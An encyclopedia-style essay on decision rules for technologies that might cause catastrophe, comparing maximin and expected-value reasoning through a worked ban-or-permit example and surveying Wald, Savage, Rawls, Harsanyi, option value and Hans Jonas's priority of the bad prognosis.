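# Worst-case precaution and expected-value reasoning about catastrophic technologies

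## The two ways of deciding, and where they disagree

Worst-case precaution and expected-value reasoning are two ways of deciding whether a society should allow a technology that might cause a catastrophe. In worst-case precaution, a decision-maker picks the choice whose worst possible result is least bad. In expected-value reasoning, the decision-maker considers every possible result, good and bad, and weights each by its probability. Advocates of the two approaches have argued over nuclear power, genetically modified crops, climate change and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The feared harms are very large, and there are often too few past cases to estimate how likely they are.

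Both approaches have exact forms in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the expected-value rule is to choose the option with the highest sum. *Maximin*, short for "maximise the minimum", is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. The philosopher Darren Bradley, in *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, compares the two rules on a bet that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and costs $5 if it lands tails. The expected value of betting is $2.50 (half of 10 minus half of 5) and that of not betting is zero, so by expected value one should bet. Under maximin one should decline, even if the prize were ten million dollars, because betting could lose $5 and declining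 loses nothing.

Decision theorists usually measure value in *utility*, which is how much an outcome matters to whoever receives it, rather than in money, because a dollar matters less to a millionaire than to a homeless person. Bradley gives the win a utility of 100 and the loss minus 80, so the bet has an expected utility of 10 and is still worth taking. A bettor who minded the loss more, at minus 120, would use the same expected-value reasoning to get minus 10 and decline.

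The probabilities are known for the coin, but not for most new technologies. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight proposed separate words for the two situations. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, by calculation or from statistics of past experience, and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He thought people usually cannot measure it because the situation is close to unique, so nobody can assemble a group of similar cases and count how often each outcome occurred. *Knightian uncertainty*, also called deep uncertainty, now means that the possible outcomes are known but no probabilities can be justified for them. When even the list of outcomes is incomplete, decision theorists call it ignorance.

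In an assessment for the research organisation RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) distinguish global catastrophic risks, which could significantly harm or set back human civilisation across the world, from existential risks, which could result in human extinction. The US Code, as published on govinfo, likewise defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Many writers treat extinction as a separate category, partly because people can rebuild after a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

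A harm is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it, or can undo it only at prohibitive cost. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody can go back in time. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and if an oil project in Alaska is delayed by five years, the oil can never be supplied when it would have been. He finds two more serious ideas behind the word. One is the loss of flexibility, because a society that cannot reverse a decision cannot use what it learns later. The other is the loss of something, such as a species, that differs in kind from whatever might compensate for it.

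The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules about protecting against unproven harms. Weak forms say that lack of proof is no reason to withhold protection, while strong forms require authorities to provide protection even without proof. Governments have written the principle into law in several wordings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists maximin as one of many interpretations; others concern standards of evidence or who bears the burden of proof.

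### One choice, two answers

Suppose a government must make a one-time decision to ban or permit a new technology. Banning it yields a value of 1 whatever happens. Permitting it yields 10 if all goes well and minus 1,000 if there is a catastrophe. The units are arbitrary, and only the proportions between the values matter.

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the government permits the technology. The expected value of permission is then

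10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p.

The two options tie when this equals 1:

10 − 1,010p = 1, so p = 9 / 1,010 ≈ 0.0089.

Permission has the higher expected value when the probability of catastrophe is below 9/1,010 (about 0.89%, or one chance in 112), and the ban does when it is above. The numerator is the value a ban gives up if the technology would have turned out well, and the denominator is the difference in value between success and catastrophe.

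Maximin doesn't require this arithmetic. The worst outcome of a ban is worth 1 and the worst outcome of permission is worth minus 1,000, so a government following maximin bans the technology. It does so at any probability above zero, whether 5% or one in a million.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected value of permission | Choice by expected value | Choice by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Permit | Permit |
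| 0.01% | 9.90 | Permit | Ban |
| 0.5% | 4.95 | Permit | Ban |
| 1% | −0.10 | Ban | Ban |
| 5% | −40.50 | Ban | Ban |

The two rules disagree only when the probability of a catastrophe is above zero but below 0.89%. The jump at the top of the table is awkward for maximin, because the rule's choice depends on whether a catastrophe is strictly impossible, and hardly anyone can show that for a new technology. Defenders of the rule have therefore limited it to threats that are in some sense realistic and to special circumstances, of which the philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why such limits are needed with a choice between an option worth 7 or 6, depending on events, and one worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

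Expected-value reasoning can also favor caution. In the example, it already recommends giving up a 98% chance of the better outcome to avoid a 2% chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe were a thousand times worse, at minus 1,000,000, the threshold for a ban would fall to 9 in 1,000,010, or roughly one in 111,000. A government using expected value would then ban a technology that was 99.99% likely to be safe. The threshold also depends on the value of success. If success were worth 100 instead of 10, with the catastrophe back at minus 1,000, the threshold would rise to 9%. Maximin recommends a ban in every version.

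Someone who calls for drastic precaution could be following either maximin or expected-value reasoning. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but gives four conditions under which it is attractive. The first is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also favour eliminating them. The two rules also agree when extinction counts as an infinite loss. Permitting a technology with any nonzero probability of causing extinction then has an expected value of minus infinity, so an expected-value reasoner will ban it whenever a follower of maximin would. Standard expected-value theory excludes this case by assigning every outcome a finite number, an assumption that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists among the contested parts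 of the theory.

People arguing over such a ban may disagree about whether anyone can state p, how heavily the minus 1,000 should weigh once p is given, or whether the ban really guarantees the 1. They often debate one of these questions while believing they are debating another.

### Whether anyone can state the probability

A minister shown the figure of 0.89% might reasonably answer that nobody knows whether p is above or below it. Under Knightian uncertainty, there is no value of p to put into the formula 10 − 1,010p, so expected value as defined gives no answer.

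One response is to use a best guess for p. Anyone who decides must in effect take a position on it, since a government that permits the technology acts as though p were below 0.89%, at least if it accepts the other numbers. Knight accepted much of this. He wrote that in a single isolated case, the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect conduct, because the person expresses an opinion as a probability and treats it like any other. He thought few cases were truly isolated, but he made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. A technology that might end civilisation looks like the same exception on a larger scale.

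The opposing view is that a guess should not carry as much weight as a measurement just because both are expressed as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about betting on three tennis matches. In the first, the bettor knows a lot about both players, including that they are evenly matched. In the second, she knows nothing about either player. In the third, she knows that one player is far better but not which one. She should presumably give each player a one-half chance of winning in all three matches, yet it seems rational to bet only on the first.

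Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases between a known probability and none at all, where analysts can put a probability within a range but can say nothing about where in the range it falls. Expected-value reasoning can still reach a verdict if the whole range is on one side of the 0.89% threshold. If p is between 0.1% and 0.5%, permission is worth between 8.99 and 4.95, which is better than the ban. If p is between 2% and 5%, the ban is better. If the range straddles the threshold, as 0.1% to 5% does, expected-value reasoning gives no verdict. With these payoffs, settling whether a probability is 10% or 40% would not change the decision, since both are far above the threshold.

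For ranges that do straddle it, decision theorists have proposed further rules. A cautious one is to find each option's lowest expected value within the range and choose the option for which it is highest. With a range of 0.1% to 5%, the lowest expected value is −40.5 for permission and 1 for the ban, so the government bans. With a range of 0.1% to 0.5%, it permits, whereas plain maximin would still require a ban. Being unsure of the probabilities therefore doesn't commit a government to maximin. How often regulators have no usable range at all is disputed. Sunstein thinks it is rare but insists that it does occur.

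### How heavily the worst outcome should count

If everyone instead accepts the payoffs and agrees that p is exactly 0.6%, permission has an expected value of 3.94, compared with 1 for the ban. Someone may still say that a possible catastrophe should get more weight than its probability.

That is a claim about how to combine outcomes, and it is easy to confuse with a claim about how bad they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than toss a coin for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate more than one cup, so the second is worth nothing to her. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but cares a lot about being guaranteed at least one. Ordinary expected-value theory can describe the second drinker's caution only by assigning her second cup less value than it has for her.

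The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a theory in 2013 that makes room for her. It starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement over it, scaled by a function r of the probability of getting that improvement. In the running example permission is worth

−1,000 + 1,010 × r(1 − p).

If r leaves probabilities unchanged, this is expected value and the threshold is again 0.89%. A cautious person might use a function such as the square, so that r(1 − p) = (1 − p)². Permission is then worth 1 when p is about 0.45%, half the earlier threshold. At the agreed probability of 0.6%, permission is worth about minus 2.1, so the cautious person bans, while the expected-value reasoner, with identical beliefs, permits. Maximin is the limiting case, in which r gives the improvement no weight unless it is certain.

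Defenders of expected value reply that the value of −1,000 assigned to the catastrophe should already include everything bad about it, including the dread of it, and that counting that badness again distorts the choice. They also argue that people who give extra weight to bad outcomes can make plans they later refuse to carry out, or turn down free information. Defenders of the extra weight answer either that these problems need not arise or that they are tolerable. More research on the technology would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree on the facts.

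### Whether the ban is safe

The example assumes that a ban yields 1 in every case, which makes maximin look simpler than it usually is. A real ban could also do harm. A ban on a crop could remove a cheap source of food from people who are short of it, and a ban on a medical technology could leave a population exposed to a disease the technology would have stopped.

If the ban carried a 0.5% chance of its own catastrophe, also worth minus 1,000, the worst cases would be equal and maximin would no longer favour either option. If the ban's catastrophe were slightly worse, at minus 1,001, a follower of maximin would have to permit the technology, even if that catastrophe were far less likely than the one permission might bring. With the catastrophe at minus 1,000, the ban's expected value would fall from 1 to about minus 4, and a government that maximised expected value would permit the technology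 as long as p was below about 1.39%.

A ban can also do damage without causing any single dramatic failure, by using up resources that a society needs elsewhere. Sunstein imagines a country that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. A government that follows maximin spends heavily on the possible catastrophes first, and removing even one might leave nothing to spend on the very likely hazards.

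Critics have used this point to argue against the precautionary principle as a whole. If acting and not acting both carry risks, they argue, a rule against taking risks forbids everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply that most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are seldom equal. This reply works well when one option risks a disaster and the other an expense. When both options risk disasters of similar size, choosing between them requires some idea of which disaster is more likely, and maximin leaves out probabilities.

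## 1950 to 1975: choosing without probabilities, and the value of waiting

Maximin leaves out probabilities because it entered decision theory as a rule for people who had none. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) traces how the statistician Abraham Wald recast statistics, between 1939 and 1950, as a theory of what to do rather than what to believe. An inspector who tests a few shells from a batch has to accept or reject the whole batch, and the two possible mistakes aren't equally serious. If he knew how often bad batches turn up, he could minimise his average loss. Wald thought such frequencies were often unknown or didn't exist, and for those cases he suggested the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest. Statisticians call this minimax because they count losses rather than gains, but it is maximin with the signs reversed.

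Wald pictured the problem as a game against Nature. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, guarding against the worst makes sense because the opponent is trying to hurt you. Wald admitted that nobody can say this of Nature, and wrote only that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it were true. He valued the rule largely for the theorems it helped him prove.

### Regret instead of loss

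Leonard Savage, a statistician who had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald, reviewed Wald's book in 1951. He thought the rule far too pessimistic if "loss" simply meant a low payoff. Savage instead measured how far each option's payoff fell short of the best payoff available in the same circumstances. Decision theorists now call this shortfall *regret*, and *minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

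In the running example, call the technology dangerous if permitting it would bring the catastrophe, and safe otherwise. The regrets are then as follows.

| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Permit | 0 | 1 − (−1,000) = 1,001 | 1,001 |

The government bans the technology, as it would under maximin, but the benefit it gives up can now affect the decision. If success were worth 2,000 instead of 10, the greatest regret from a ban would be 1,999, and the government would permit the technology, although under maximin it would still ban it.

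Savage also objected that maximin could make evidence useless. Suppose scientists offer a free test that gives the wrong answer once in a thousand times, and the government considers permitting the technology only if it passes. If the technology is in fact dangerous, this policy has an expected value of 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.001. An outright ban is worth 1, so a follower of Wald's rule ignores the test and bans the technology. Even a perfect test would only tie with the ban in the worst case. Under minimax regret, the government uses the test, because following it has a maximum expected regret of 1.001, compared with 9 for the ban.

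The best defence of the rule in Savage's review concerned groups. He thought a single person always has some opinion about the odds and can act on it, but a group whose members disagree has no obvious reason to prefer one member's odds to another's. It can compromise by working out each act's expected loss under each member's odds, and choosing the act whose largest loss is smallest. Suppose one minister puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 5%. A ban has an expected loss of 7.99 by the first minister's odds, and permission has an expected loss of 41.5 by the second's, so the cabinet bans. If the more worried minister had said 1%, the expected loss from permission would have been only 1.1, and the cabinet would permit. This is a more attractive argument for governments than the one about a hostile Nature, but it uses probabilities throughout, and someone still has to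 decide whose opinions are reasonable enough to count.

### Equal chances, or personal ones

A much older proposal is to treat every possibility as equally likely when there is no reason to think otherwise. Philosophers call this the *principle of insufficient reason*, or the principle of indifference, and associate it with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If "safe" and "dangerous" each have a probability of one half, permission in the running example has an expected value of (10 − 1,000) / 2 = −495, so the government bans the technology.

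With two options and two outcomes, this principle always gives the same answer as minimax regret. Under both rules, the government compares the gain of 9 from permitting the technology if it is safe with the loss of 1,001 from permitting it if it is dangerous.

But the answer depends on how the official lists the outcomes. If he divides "safe" into "very useful" and "moderately useful", there are three possibilities, and the chance of catastrophe falls from a half to a third, although nobody has learned anything. If he listed 112 harmless outcomes, each worth 10, beside the one catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe would be 1 in 113, just under the threshold of 9/1,010, and the government would permit the technology.

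Savage took a different approach in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He set down axioms of consistent preference and proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as if maximising expected utility, using probabilities that measure the person's own confidence. One axiom requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. The probabilities need not come from statistics, because an observer can in principle work them out from the person's choices. On this view, nobody who chooses consistently chooses without probabilities. By 1961, as Giocoli recounts, Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

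The theorem shows that consistent choices can be described by probabilities, but not that those probabilities are well founded. Two ministers could both satisfy every axiom and still reach opposite decisions about the technology, because one acts as if the risk were 0.01% and the other as if it were 5%.

### Rawls's three conditions

Most decision theorists had by then come to agree with Savage. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, says maximin was popular in the decade after the mid-1940s, before its paradoxes became widely known. Rawls revived it in 1971 in *A Theory of Justice*, a book about the principles of a just society. He imagined people choosing those principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in society. Because each of them might turn out to be the worst-off person, Rawls argued, they would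 allow economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off.

He did not think that maximin was a good rule in general, and he wrote as much. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and drew on the economist William Fellner for three features that make it plausible:

- The chooser does not know the probabilities, or has only very insecure estimates of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
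- The other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Rawls added that these features work best in combination, and that maximin applies most clearly when all three are present to the highest degree.

In the running example, a loss of 1,000 is clearly hard to accept, and the probability may well be unknown, so whether Rawls's conditions are met depends on whether the government cares about the difference between 1 and 10. A rich country offered slightly better packaging might not care, but a poor one offered a cheaper staple crop certainly would. Rawls's conditions then give the poor country no reason to use maximin, however little anyone knows about the odds. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later built a precautionary principle on these conditions, and the condition about gains is the hardest to meet for any technology that people badly want.

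Rawls also discussed a case that shows why the condition about gains matters. One option yields either 0 or n, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. When n is 1,000, a follower of maximin chooses the second option, giving up a possible 1,000 to guarantee at least 0.001. Rawls agreed that following maximin becomes irrational at some value of n, but answered that such lopsided choices would not arise in designing a society's basic institutions, given equal liberties and open access to positions. There is no similar assurance about how the gains from new technologies compare with their losses.

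### The job in Chicago

John Harsanyi, an economist who had used an idea like the veil of ignorance before Rawls did, attacked maximin with an example from ordinary life. You live in New York and have two job offers. One is tedious and badly paid but in New York. The other is excellent but in Chicago, and to take it you would have to fly there the next day on a plane that might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job, so maximin requires you to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however much you want to go. Harsanyi added that someone who lived by maximin could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

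He thought the underlying fault was a failure of continuity, because a crash should have less influence on the decision as its probability shrinks towards zero.

The example counts against maximin as a general rule, but not against Rawls's narrower use of it. Two of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin fail here, because air travellers have crash statistics and this traveller cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi also claimed, more broadly, that maximin gives sensible results only where it nearly agrees with expected utility, and that expected utility gives the more reasonable answer wherever the two differ widely.

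Rawls replied to such counterexamples in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that maximin was meant for large-scale questions, not for a doctor deciding how to treat patients. Harsanyi asked how many people a question must affect to count as large-scale, and restated his medical examples for whole populations. Rawls also wrote in the 1974 paper that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices were "two very different things", and he gave reasons only for the standard of fairness. Those reasons are of little use to someone who wants to ban a dangerous technology and needs the rule for uncertain choices to justify the ban.

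Harsanyi also denied that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Suppose he offers you a choice of two free bets, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and the other paying $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be silly. If you take the first, you act as if the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half, and if you take the second, at most one half. He argued that a follower of maximin likewise acts as if the worst outcome had a probability of one, or nearly one.

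The running example shows that this last step does not always follow. A government that bans the technology is acting as if p were at least 0.89%, which is far below one, so a single cautious decision may reflect quite a modest estimate of the danger. Harsanyi's conclusion does hold for someone who follows maximin whatever the payoffs. If success were worth a million, a ban would have the higher expected value only if p were above about 99.9%, but a follower of maximin would still ban the technology whatever the value of p.

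### Does maximin require infinite risk aversion?

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Musgrave similarly objected that people would choose maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk. Musgrave pointed out that people may well accept a lower guaranteed minimum for a chance of larger gains. Arrow showed mathematically that maximin is the limit of expected-utility reasoning as aversion to risk grows without bound. In the running example, greater dread of the catastrophe likewise lowers the threshold for a ban, but no finite dread lowers it to zero.

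This argument presupposes a probability, because economists measure risk aversion by how people choose between gambles with given odds. An official might permit the technology if its risk were known to be one in a million, but ban it when nobody can offer any figure. She is not infinitely averse to risk, since she accepts a known risk of the same catastrophe. She is cautious because the probability is unknown. Rawls argued similarly in *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave* (1974), where he treated risk aversion as a consequence of his argument, not an assumption in it.

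Followers of Savage can answer that the official must have some personal probability in mind when she imposes the ban, and that hers is above 0.89%. That may describe her behaviour, but it gives her no reason to trust the number. The charge therefore fails where probabilities are missing, unless one already accepts that rational people always act on personal probabilities.

Arrow and Musgrave's objection applies again even if regulators know the probability only roughly, as long as they know it is small. If experts agree on a range well below 0.89%, someone who still insists on maximin is refusing a large expected gain at every probability they consider possible, and only extreme aversion to risk would explain that.

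### The value of waiting

All these rules treat the decision as one a government must make now. In his wartime work, Wald had already studied decisions that can be put off to gather more evidence. In 1943 a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained that statisticians' trials of firing methods used up far too many shells, when an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds which method was better. Wald devised a test in which the experimenter decides after each observation whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or make another observation.

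Two papers from 1974 applied a similar idea to irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, working independently, considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. A society that preserves the area can still build there if it later learns that the area is worth little, but once it builds, it cannot get the area back. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call *option value*, because it keeps the choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict development to some extent.

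Their result doesn't depend on risk aversion. Arrow had criticised maximin for requiring infinite risk aversion, but this reason for caution applies even to someone who only maximises expected value. Sunstein compares such caution to buying land that contains gold when mining is still too expensive. The buyer may never dig, but owning the land lets her do so if costs fall.

The term has an older meaning in environmental economics, where it refers to what people will pay to be able to visit a place they may never visit. To avoid confusion, many economists call Arrow and Fisher's idea *quasi-option value*. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and more can be learned by waiting.

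Suppose the probability of catastrophe in the running example is 0.5%. Permission now is worth 4.95 and a ban is worth 1. Now add the possibility of waiting a year, at a cost of 1, to find out for certain whether the technology is dangerous. There is a 99.5% chance that it proves safe, and the government then permits it and gets 10. There is a 0.5% chance that it proves dangerous, and the government then bans it and gets 1. Waiting is worth

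0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 1 − 1 = 8.955.

That is 4.005 more than permission now, even though permission already looked better than a ban. The government should wait at any cost below 5.005.

If the government learns nothing during the year, the gain from waiting disappears. It still faces a 0.5% risk, still prefers permission, and has lost 1 to the delay, so waiting is worth 3.95. A moratorium may come close to this if no research is done or if the technology's dangers show up only in use. But even imperfect research can make waiting better than immediate permission. If the research never raises a false alarm, it only has to detect a dangerous technology more than about 20% of the time.

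With perfect learning, waiting is worth 9 − 9p at any probability p of catastrophe, which gives the following comparison.

| Probability of catastrophe | Permit now | Ban now | Wait and learn | Best by expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.90 | 1 | 9.00 | Permit now |
| 0.5% | 4.95 | 1 | 8.955 | Wait |
| 5% | −40.50 | 1 | 8.55 | Wait |
| 50% | −495 | 1 | 4.50 | Wait |
| 95% | −949.50 | 1 | 0.45 | Ban now |

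Waiting is best at every probability from about 0.1% to 89%, so ministers who could not agree whether the risk was above or below 0.89% may no longer need to settle that question. The table also weakens the case for permanent bans, because at a 5% risk, banning the technology for good is worth 7.55 less than finding out first.

A government following maximin would not wait. At worst, it loses 1 by waiting and then has to ban the technology anyway, for a total of 0, while an immediate ban guarantees 1. A government following minimax regret would wait, because its greatest regret would then be only 1, whether the technology proves safe or dangerous. Savage's complaint that maximin can make evidence worthless matters most here, where the government most needs evidence. Recent models of when to launch advanced AI include the same trade-off between delay and learning.

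### Precautions that nobody can undo

Option value can also be a reason to delay precautions. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the harm it is meant to prevent, particularly when the money goes into equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet that its owners cannot readily convert. Economists who study business investment had developed a parallel theory about when a firm should sink money into a project. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how the two theories are related.

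Suppose the technology in the running example is already in use, again with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and that a safety system would prevent the catastrophe entirely at an unrecoverable cost of 3. Installing the system now gives 10 − 3 = 7. If free research will show within a year whether the technology is dangerous, and no catastrophe can happen before then, the government does better to wait and install the system only if it is. Waiting is worth 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 7 = 9.985.

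The advantage of waiting shrinks if the catastrophe might come before the research is finished. With these numbers, installing the system at once is better if more than about 59% of the danger falls within the first year. Climate policy involves irreversible commitments of both kinds, since power stations and factories are expensive to replace and some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Sunstein calls the two strategies "wait and learn" and "act, then learn", and thinks acting first may be best for climate change because early precautions preserve flexibility for later generations.

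## 1973 to 2002: Hans Jonas and the priority of the bad prognosis

Waiting helps only if a society can learn what it needs to know before it has to act. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Hans Jonas (1972) doubted that it could. Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher, began as a historian of ancient religion and came to the ethics of technology through the philosophy of biology (Bertrand, 2019, *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*). He gave the essay as a lecture in Los Angeles, published it in a journal in 1973 and reworked it as the first chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. The second chapter contains his rule for choosing between hopeful and frightening forecasts, which often gives the same answer as maximin. Jonas derived the rule from a duty towards the future of humanity rather than from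 a theory of choice.

### Why foresight falls behind

Jonas argued that older moral rules concern people who are alive at the same time. Anyone can follow "love thy neighbour" without knowing any science, and Kant thought that ordinary intelligence was enough to tell right from wrong. People could leave the distant effects of their actions to chance or providence, because they believed that nothing they did could seriously damage the sea or the soil. Modern technology changed this because its effects spread across the planet, are often irreversible and accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions for which past experience is no guide.

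Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to know what their technology will do, but that they cannot fully meet it. Engineers building a machine need to predict only that it will work. Predicting what millions of such machines will do to society and living nature over a century takes more science than building them, which already uses the best science there is. In the book Jonas adds that the whole system is too complex even for computers, that human beings keep surprising one another, and that nobody can foresee future inventions without having already invented them.

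Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a good example. Manufacturers introduced them around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators, and chemists first warned in 1974 that they might destroy the ozone layer. Nobody could have discovered the problem in 1930, however careful they were. Jonas considers such ignorance a reason for restraint, which he sees as the next best thing to wisdom.

He also thought that existing ethical principles could not provide the duty he wanted. Kant's test is whether everyone could act on a principle without contradiction, but there is no contradiction in the idea that humanity might end, or that people now alive might secure their happiness by means that prevent later generations from existing. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He worded it in four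 ways, and the plainest is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He addressed it to governments more than to individuals, since hardly any private choice has effects on that scale. He complained that representative government considers only present interests, because the unborn cannot lobby it.

Jonas's argument that humanity must continue starts from biology. He holds that living things have purposes, that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that human beings are the only creatures who can take responsibility for the rest. Bertrand considers this the weak point of the system because it needs a rational metaphysics that Jonas never manages to establish. Jonas partly conceded this. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, cites an endnote where Jonas grants that his basic axiom exploits a spontaneous preference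 for one of two logically possible views. Few people need much persuading that humanity should continue, but the step from that claim to a rule about forecasts needs more defence.

### A rule for conflicting forecasts

Jonas expected his ethics to fail in politics. If a disaster is only possible, a good outcome is possible too, so anyone with an interest in going ahead can pick the most favourable forecast. They can also say that too little is known to justify giving up a definite benefit, and that there will be time to fix things later. Jonas pointed out that the distant harms are so much larger than the near benefits that their size should make up for a good deal of doubt. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, but he did not trust people to reason this way when they could choose the probabilities themselves.

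He wanted a fixed rule instead, now known as the *priority of the bad prognosis*. Under this rule, a credible forecast of disaster outweighs a forecast of benefit when humanity's existence or nature is at stake. *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology* (Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, 2020) quotes him in English as saying that the prophecy of doom deserves "greater heed than the prophecy of bliss". Jonas did not mean the rule as advice for private decisions, in which he thought people do best to ignore remote hopes and fears as idle fantasies.

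Jonas gave three grounds for the rule. One is that a large venture is like shooting at a target, with a single bullseye and countless ways to miss. People can tolerate many misses in small matters for the sake of an occasional hit, but none in very large and irreversible ones. Evolution can survive countless errors and keep its few successes because it takes small steps and never risks everything at once. Modern technology replaces those small steps with a few enormous ones and so loses that protection.

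The comparison combines a weak claim with a much better one. The weak claim is that failure is more likely because there are more ways to fail. A bridge can be badly designed in countless ways, but most bridges stand because engineers don't choose designs at random. Counting the ways to fail applies the principle of insufficient reason again, and the result still depends on how one divides up the outcomes. The better claim is that some errors leave nobody to learn from them. A company that tries a hundred small inventions, each with a one-in-five chance of earning 10 and otherwise losing 1, can expect to finish about 120 ahead despite about eighty failures. But it can't rely on that average if a single failure might close the company.

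Another reason is that technical developments gather momentum. People start them for some short-term goal, and the results then drive the process beyond anything they had planned. Jonas writes that we are free to take the first step but become slaves at the second. Theis (2019) lists the forces involved, including competition, population growth, political control and the hope of an ever better life, and adds that each innovation spreads quickly around the world.

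Jonas's argument about momentum is a reply to anyone who promises to correct mistakes later, and its force depends on how likely a correction is. Suppose the probability of catastrophe in the running example is 5%, but a government that permits the technology may be able to stop it in time if it proves dangerous, with a result worth 0. Permitting the technology then has a higher expected value than banning it only if the chance of stopping it in time is above 83%. If Jonas is right about momentum, officials who think they could easily reach that figure are probably wrong. But momentum can sometimes be overcome, although Jonas writes as if it never can. After half a century of CFC use, governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals and later phased most of them out, helped by industry's ability to make substitutes. They have had much less success with fossil fuels.

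His remaining argument concerns what is at stake more than the odds. People with nothing to lose can sensibly gamble on any change. Jonas denied that humanity has nothing to lose, because evolution has given it the capacity to recognise truth, judge values and act freely. Anyone who proposes to redesign human beings relies on that capacity. If she thinks it is inadequate, she isn't qualified to redesign anything, and if she thinks it is adequate, she concedes that humanity has something precious to lose. Jonas concluded that the choice is between a finite gain and an infinite loss, which nobody can weigh against each other.

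The dilemma is too simple. A surgeon with bad eyesight can judge that she needs glasses, and people can trust human judgement enough to see that human memory or health could be better. Jonas has a stronger case for protecting the capacity to judge itself, since a society that damaged it might be unable to recognise the mistake. The appeal to infinity also runs into a problem if a ban has some tiny chance of ending in extinction, because both options then have an expected value of minus infinity and comparing them cannot favour either one.

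### What one may gamble with

Jonas thought these grounds depended on a principle about gambling. Every action is partly a bet, because nobody fully controls the results, and Jonas asks what a person is allowed to risk.

Strictly speaking, people may bet only what belongs to them. But nobody could live that way, since almost anything a person does affects others, and so does doing nothing. Jonas therefore allows people to put others' interests at risk, provided they don't stake something important for a trivial end.

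Jonas holds that no one may stake everything that other people have for personal advantage, or even for personal survival. He allows that a political leader may sometimes risk the nation's existence in a war for the nation's own sake, but only to avert a supreme evil, such as a terrible future under a conqueror, and never to win a magnificent future. He reasons that people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil.

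Jonas argues that large technological ventures do not qualify for this exception because they are meant to improve on what people already have. People who give up an improvement lose only something they do not need, whereas pursuing it may destroy what they cannot do without.

Even a leader who goes to war assumes that humanity will survive, so Jonas denies that a leader may use means that could wipe it out, even to save the nation. A leader can suppose that citizens would agree to a desperate defence, but nobody can obtain or presume future humanity's agreement to its own non-existence. Jonas would reject such an agreement as invalid even if someone did presume it. He allows that an individual may have a right to suicide, but holds that humanity has no such right because it has an unconditional duty to exist.

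Jonas bases the rule on the axiom that nobody may ever make the existence or the essence of "man as a whole" a stake "in the hazards of action". He compares humanity to a patient whose doctors should prefer an inadequate palliative to a promising cure that might kill, although an individual patient may choose differently.

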